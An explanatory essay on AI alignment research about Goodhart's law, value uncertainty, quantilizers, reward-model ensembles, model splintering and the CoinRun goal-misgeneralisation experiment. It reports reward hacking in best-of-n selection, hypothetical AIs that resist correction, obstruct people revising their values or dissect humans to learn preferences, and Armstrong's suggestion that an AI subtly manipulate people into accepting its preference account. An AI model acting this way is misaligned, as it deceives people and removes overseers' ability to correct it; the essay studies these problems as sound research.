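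In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth uses a simple model to show that the harm from omitting a variable depends on the circumstances. Value is the sum of happiness and beauty, each of which is harder to increase the higher it is, and the optimiser maximises only happiness. Happiness ends at about 4.25 and beauty at 0, its minimum. Total value falls if both started at 3, but rises slightly if both started at 2. Armstrong responded to the problem of missing variables by studying how an AI could add them as it learns.

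A commenter on the 2021 post objected that the mixture fails if an opponent chooses the unknown variables, and gave the example of landmines. Suppose an opponent places one mine on one of two roads. A driver who considers the roads equally dangerous and always takes the left one will hit the mine every time, because the opponent will put it there. Choosing at random halves the risk. The commenter thought this reasoning resembled the worst-case rule, since the driver plans for the worst placement of the mine. The resemblance is only partial, because a rule that scores each road by its own worst case rates them equally, which gives the driver no reason to randomise.

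An AI that searches hard for high-scoring plans tends to find the ones that its candidate value functions score too highly. This can have an effect similar to that of deliberately placed mines, even though nobody arranges human values that way.

### Quantilizers and pessimism

The quantilizer, designed by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, also relies on random choice. It ranks ordinary actions by V and picks at random from the best fraction q. If one ordinary action in 10,000 is catastrophic and q is 1%, the chance of picking a catastrophic one is at most 1 in 100, whereas a maximiser might pick one every time. Demski liked that designers can safely use a smaller q when they are more certain of the utility function.

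In *"How conservative" should the partial maximisers be?* (April 2020), Armstrong objected that nobody has a principled way to set q, or the equivalent number in a pessimistic AI. A setting that is safe in one possible world may be disastrous in another. He also asked what a cautious AI should do if it finds an unexpected red button connected to nuclear weapons. The answer depends on whether the button starts or cancels a launch. A mixture also requires setting numbers, such as the one in ten above, but these are estimates that evidence could correct.

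Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, gives a statistical argument for pessimism. An AI that compares many options tends to choose one it has overestimated. Among 40 options with independent, normally distributed errors, about two estimates will be off by more than two standard deviations, and one of those will probably be too high. If the options are otherwise similar, the AI will probably choose that one. Subtracting two standard deviations from every estimate corrects for this and favours options the AI knows well. For 200,000 options, the same calculation gives about 4.4 standard deviations, though Dearnaley suggests five. This also gives the AI a reason to investigate promising options safely, since evidence reduces the amount subtracted.

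Dearnaley thinks statisticians solved this form of Goodhart's law decades ago. An ideal Bayesian would already allow for such errors, so the correction is for AIs that can only approximate Bayesian reasoning and doesn't contradict Armstrong. But the correction requires a good estimate of how large the errors are and how much the options share them.

The two positions come even closer in Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. Their subject is reward models, which learn from human judgements to score a language model's answers. When several reward models disagree about an answer, developers can use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The paper derives all of these, the last as an approximation, from one formula:

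score = −β × log(average of e^(−r/β)),

where r is each model's score and a smaller β means more pessimism. Suppose eight models give an answer 1 and two give it −1. The formula gives nearly 0.6, the plain average, when β is very large. It gives 0.18 when β is 1, −0.60 when β is 0.25, and approaches −1, the lowest score, as β approaches zero.

Ranking answers by this formula gives the same order as ranking them by the average of −e^(−r/β), because taking the logarithm doesn't change the order. That average is an ordinary mixture in which low scores count for more, so Armstrong's claim holds for this whole family of rules, whose limit is the worst-case rule. His objection about settings also applies, since somebody has to choose β. Hahami and colleagues set it equal to a number that developers already use to keep a model close to its original behaviour, but they did so for simplicity and say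 the two need not match.

### Experiments with penalised rewards

Penalties for uncertainty can work in practice. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model write up to 512 answers per school mathematics problem, and a reward model chose the answer it scored highest. As the number of answers grew, accuracy rose to 79.3% and then fell to 71.5%, because the reward model increasingly chose wrong answers that looked good. The team then trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. Its predictions are poor on unusual answers, so they subtracted its prediction error from the reward. With this penalty, accuracy at 512 answers was 81.1%.

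The penalty helped less on harder problems. On difficult reasoning tasks with 512 answers to choose from, accuracy was 1.7% with the reward model alone and 11.0% with the penalty added. It was 22.1% when Yu and colleagues ignored the reward model and chose the most typical answer. The penalty measures how unfamiliar an answer is, which is only an indirect sign that its reward is wrong. In one example, the penalty ruled out a long, wrong answer that also lacked the required format, but it might also rule out a good answer in an unusual style.

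*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) mathematically describes a different weakness of disagreement between reward models. If every evaluator makes the same mistake, averaging doesn't remove it and their disagreement doesn't reveal it. When the errors of any two evaluators have a correlation of 0.5, using four evaluators instead of one reduces the variance of the average error to 62.5% of the original, and using 100 reduces it only to 50.5%. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can identify the shared error from the scores alone. This makes Demski's worry about mixing flawed proxies precise, because candidates that all omit the same value will agree about a plan that destroys it.

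They also compared six ways of combining up to five evaluators, including taking the lowest score and penalizing disagreement. With 32 answers to choose from on each of 120 mathematics problems, no method clearly selected better answers than the plain average. The test was hard for every method because only 3% of the answers were correct.

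## Ambiguous values, missing concepts and Armstrong's later research

In the comments on the 2019 post, Wei Dai raised the concern that even if an AI's uncertainty about people's values prevents Goodhart effects, it may not do so for long. If the AI eventually resolves its uncertainty, it becomes an ordinary maximiser and the protection ends. If it never does, it will keep using resources on values that people might have held but don't, and it may resist anyone who tries to change its goal.

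### Why uncertainty is not enough for correction

Wei Dai was drawing on an earlier analysis by Jessica Taylor, the designer of the quantilizer. Taylor asked whether uncertainty about values could make an AI corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction and shutdown. The idea is attractive because an uncertain AI has a reason to consult people. In a made-up example, an AI thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to people and a 40% chance of losing them 10. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average, while asking first and dropping the plan if people object is worth 6.

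But this AI values people only as a source of information. Taylor considered several models of the person whose values the AI is learning. If the person knows their own utility function and knows about the AI, they should write the function down, but nobody can do that. If they don't know about the AI, it has to learn from their behaviour, so it benefits from putting them in situations that reveal their values, such as real dilemmas about whom to save. An AI that could examine the person's brain might take it apart, predict every answer the person would give, and have no further use for them.

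The outcome is little better if people are uncertain about their own values. If they have no way to learn more, they should maximise a weighted average of the possibilities, which works like a known utility function. If they can learn more, the AI will either keep them alive as moral sensors or, as before, take their brains apart.

In the example above, an AI that had already predicted the answer would gain nothing by asking. That would be fine if it learned values in a sound way, but people want to be able to correct an AI because its way of learning may be wrong. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes an AI that would regard itself as incomplete, as its programmers do, and would welcome correction even when its own calculations strongly favoured something else. One commenter on Taylor's analysis suggested, more directly, that the AI learn how people want it to behave. It shouldn't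 be hard for it to learn that people would rather it accept their corrections than dissect the people to find out what those corrections would have been.

Armstrong replied to Wei Dai that he wasn't trying to design a corrigible AI. He had in mind something closer to a low-impact AI, which avoids changing the world too much. He also rejected the assumption in Taylor's models that people have a utility function which enough observation would reveal.

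### Fuzziness

Armstrong argued that some ambiguity in people's values, which he called fuzziness, would remain even with complete knowledge of the universe and of human brains. In his example, a person has never thought about population ethics, the part of philosophy that compares futures with different numbers of people. An AI runs 100 reasonable simulations that introduce the person to the subject in slightly different ways. In 45 of them, the person endorses total utilitarianism, which ranks futures by the sum of everyone's wellbeing. In 15 they choose average utilitarianism, which ranks futures by wellbeing per person, and in 40 they choose a compromise.

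The AI now has complete information about the opinions this person might form, but no further fact would show which one is really theirs. Somebody has to decide how to turn 45, 15 and 40 into a single goal.

The sharpest option is to adopt the most common view and ignore the others. A fuzzier option is to put the three views on a common scale and add them up with weights of 45, 15 and 40. Designers who worry about losing something valuable could use equal weights, or a smooth minimum, which stays close to the lowest score. The table applies these options to three invented futures, each scored from 0 to 10 under each view. The smooth minimum used in the table is −log(0.45e^(−t) + 0.15e^(−a) + 0.40e^(−c)), where t, a and c are the total, average and compromise scores.

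| Future | Total view | Average view | Compromise | Weighted sum | Smooth minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enormous population, lives barely worth living | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6.10 | 1.85 |
| Large population, fairly good lives | 8 | 2 | 9 | 7.50 | 3.89 |
| Smaller population, very good lives | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6.55 | 6.43 |

An AI that followed only the most common view would create the enormous population, although 55 of the 100 simulations ended in a different view. The weighted sum also favours the enormous population, while the smooth minimum favours the smaller one. Equal weights favour the smaller one too, but only by 6.67 to 6.33.

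An AI would maximise the same weighted sum if it were 45% sure of the total view, 15% sure of the average view and 40% sure of the compromise. But an uncertain AI would expect more evidence to single out one view, whereas a fuzzy one keeps its mixture however much it learns. Armstrong therefore concluded that Taylor's critique doesn't apply. This only partly answers the critique, because the AI still has to get the weights from somewhere, and once it has them it has no reason to let anyone change them.

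Wei Dai made much the same objection. If the fuzziness never goes away, the AI could waste an astronomical amount of resources. People could limit the waste by shutting it down early, but only if it let them, so their safety would depend mostly on corrigibility. Without corrigibility, the AI might even obstruct people who were trying to clarify their own values, because they might, for instance, settle on the average view and want to replace its mixture.

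Armstrong agreed that the fuzziness would never fully go away. He was willing to accept a known loss to avoid the likely failure of maximising a single wrong candidate, especially since he thought human values have diminishing returns. Suppose an AI divides its resources equally among four candidate values, only one of which people hold. Three quarters of the resources are wasted, but with square-root returns the remaining quarter achieves half of what the whole would have. Putting everything into one candidate with a 40% chance of being right would achieve 40% on average, and nothing six times out of ten. With linear returns, the equal split achieves only 25%, so choosing the single candidate does better on average. Even then, Armstrong thought fuzziness could be worthwhile if Goodhart effects were likely enough to ruin the alternative.

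This answers the complaint about waste but does not solve the AI's resistance to correction. Armstrong said he was also working on other approaches and did not know which would succeed.

### The 2019 research agenda

If no fact determines what people value, designers must decide how an AI should extend the incomplete values people have. Armstrong pointed out that image classifiers involve similar decisions. He and his colleagues consistently misidentified one photograph of a cat, and anyone might deliberately label a photo of a friend "dog" if the friend is holding a sign that says kidnappers will release him in exchange for that label. A classifier that has really learned what a dog is must therefore label some photos differently from the people who labeled them.

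Armstrong therefore revised his advice to say that designers should model the fuzziness in their values and the properties they would want any extension of those values to have. Modelling their own uncertainty was useful only as a means to this. He admitted that this was a high standard, since a system that met it would have recognised adversarial examples (images altered to fool a classifier) as a problem before anyone had thought of them.

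The AI also needs to know where to look for values. As Steiner had objected, the model that predicts people best may contain nothing like a preference, and an AI that relies on a single model of a person may follow it "off a metaphorical cliff". Armstrong had earlier co-written a proof that nobody can infer a person's preferences from behaviour without assuming something about how rational the person is. For example, someone who loses at chess may be trying to win but playing badly, or may be losing on purpose.

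In June 2019 Armstrong published a research agenda that openly makes such an assumption. It defines preferences as comparisons inside people's own mental models. He explained the idea in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). Someone who would rather see a film with a friend than alone is imagining the film, themselves and the friend, and almost nothing else affects the comparison. Armstrong calls such a comparison a partial preference.

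The AI has to identify these models, work out what their parts refer to and estimate how strongly the person holds each preference. Because people have few preferences in mind at any moment, it also considers how they would answer hypothetical questions, which must be short so that asking them doesn't change the answers. The AI then groups similar preferences, extends them to new situations, puts them on a common scale and adds them up. Preferences about oneself, such as wanting to believe only the truth, are more fragile, so by default the AI combines them more cautiously, for example with a smooth minimum. People's preferences about their own preferences, such as wanting to be more generous, raise or lower the weights.

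The Goodhart argument matters in practice because the full procedure involves millions of hypothetical answers, so a real AI could maximise only an approximation of the result, which is another proxy. The agenda cites Armstrong's argument that maximising the approximation is safe if the AI accounts for uncertainty and fuzziness, and notes that others dispute this. Armstrong also argued that a very intelligent AI should avoid any failure that people could easily recognise. For example, it might consider ending all human contact because contact is sometimes painful, but it would know that most people don't want total loneliness.

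The agenda also offers a better kind of patch. Designers who infer values from what people say might add a rule to ignore certain lies. If the AI knows that the rule exists because those statements differ from what the speaker is thinking, it can write similar rules for cases the designers never encountered.

Armstrong gave the whole approach at least a 10% chance of leading to a safe AI. He thought the first part, finding the partial preferences, was the most important, although people argued more about how to combine them. One commenter, who valued positive conscious experiences, had no idea how an AI could extend that preference to arbitrary physical systems. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning couldn't yet do it.

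The agenda doesn't solve Wei Dai's problem about correction either. Armstrong expected people to reject a machine's account of what they "really" prefer just because a machine had produced it. He suggested that if the account was safe enough, people might want the AI to subtly manipulate them towards accepting it. A commenter objected that anyone who discovered this would trust the AI even less.

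### When a concept splinters

In the interview, Armstrong said that people's values are hardest to deal with where they are underdefined. If an elected leader starts acting like an autocrat, people may have one preference about resisting tyranny and another about respecting elections, and neither quite fits the situation. The problem is worse if an AI lacks a relevant concept altogether. Armstrong conceded in 2021 that Goodhart effects will always remain when key variables are missing. If an AI's goal includes only world GDP and human survival, no weighting of the two will make it take people's happiness into account.

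He hoped to deal with such gaps by studying model splintering, a concept he had introduced in 2020. A goal splinters when the AI moves to a new model of the world in which the concepts that defined the goal no longer fit. People in honour cultures, for example, would have thought of "honour" as one thing, though it covered reputation, chastity, integrity and revenge. An AI that an ancient Greek had told to increase honour would eventually have found that these no longer occurred together. Armstrong expected the concept of happiness to splinter in the same way.

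In his formal version, a model consists of a set of features, a set of environments where the model applies, and probabilities that connect the features. His example uses two imaginary kinds of object. Rubes are smooth red cubes that don't glow at night, and bleggs are furry blue eggs that do. An AI that learns to count rubes might be counting red things, smooth things, cubes, things that don't glow, or any weighted combination of these whose weights add up to 1. All these rules agree on the training objects. But for a furry red cube that doesn't glow, the colour rule counts 1, the texture rule counts 0, and equal weights give 0.75.

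This test can also detect features that nobody considered during training. Suppose every rube in the training set contained palladium and every blegg contained vanadium, but the AI learns about the metals only later. It then also finds rubes that contain vanadium. Counting palladium objects would have fitted the training data as well as counting red ones, so the AI can tell that its goal has become ambiguous.

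This kind of discovery might help with Wei Dai's earlier example of a terrible computation that the designers had confidently valued at 0. If every mind in the training data was both biological and able to suffer, an AI that learned to separate these features could ask which one mattered. But it would still have to recognise the computation as similar to a mind.

An AI could also use splintering to judge when to be cautious, an ability Armstrong had found missing from quantilizers. The AI could act normally while all reasonable versions of its goal agreed, and hold back or ask people when the versions diverged. Deciding which versions are reasonable is difficult. "Count every red object except this one" also fits the training data, and if that version were allowed, almost any new object would splinter the goal. Armstrong therefore considered only "natural" versions, and admitted that his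 definition of these relied on vague terms. A commenter warned that such measures prevent many failures but will never detect every one.

Armstrong also wanted to protect features that had never varied during training. An AI trained to tell happy people from sad ones might replace all people with humanoid robots, because nothing in its data indicated that being human mattered. One remedy is to add α × log Q to the reward, where Q is the probability of a world under the training model and α sets the strength of the penalty. If α is 1, a robot world with a reward of 10 and a probability of one in a million scores 10 − 13.8 = −3.8. A human world with a reward of 8 and a probability of one in ten scores 8 − 2.3 = 5.7.

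Armstrong recognised that the penalty is too broad, because it applies to anything unlike the training data, including a later date. He suggested that designers list the features that are allowed to change. They could forget some of these too, but the AI would then be too cautious rather than take too many risks.

A later proposal, *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*, applies a similar idea to an AI built on the same principles as the human brain. A monitor would detect when the AI rates one part of a plan very good and another very bad, as people do when they consider killing one person to save several. Designers could then either give every part a veto, or pause the AI and choose a side. An acknowledged difficulty is that somebody has to set the monitor's threshold, and a poor setting would either paralyse the AI or miss important conflicts.

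### Concept extrapolation and CoinRun

By 2022 Armstrong had left Oxford for a start-up called Aligned AI. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, introduces him as the company's "head boffin". Concept extrapolation means extending a concept to situations where it has splintered. For example, some researchers had tried to limit an AI's power by preserving its ability to achieve various other goals. Armstrong thought this measure tracked power in typical situations but not in general. He thought an AI that could extend the concept of power correctly would have a low impact.

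The company tested its method on CoinRun, a video game that is a standard test of goal misgeneralisation. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which a system's abilities carry over to new situations but its goal does not. During training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. Ordinary agents learn to go right, which is simpler. When the coin is somewhere else, they run past it unless it is in their way.

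*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reported that an agent called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) solved this problem without new reward information. ACE explores levels where the coin has moved and nobody has supplied rewards. It then reinterprets its training data and finds two goals that fit the old rewards but differ in the new levels. An agent in this position can be prudent and satisfy both goals by collecting the coin and then running to the right.

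The result shows that an agent can discover an ambiguity in its own reward, as Armstrong's theory requires. But ACE could explore the new levels, and it had to separate only two goals, both based on things visible on the screen. The experiment did not test whether an agent could notice a value it had no concept for, or whether it could cope when no action satisfies every candidate goal.

Armstrong told Fortune (2023) that ACE could also let developers see how a system has interpreted its objective, and that a language model might one day describe that objective in words. Aligned AI had recently raised $730,000 at a $24 million valuation and had a patent pending on ACE.
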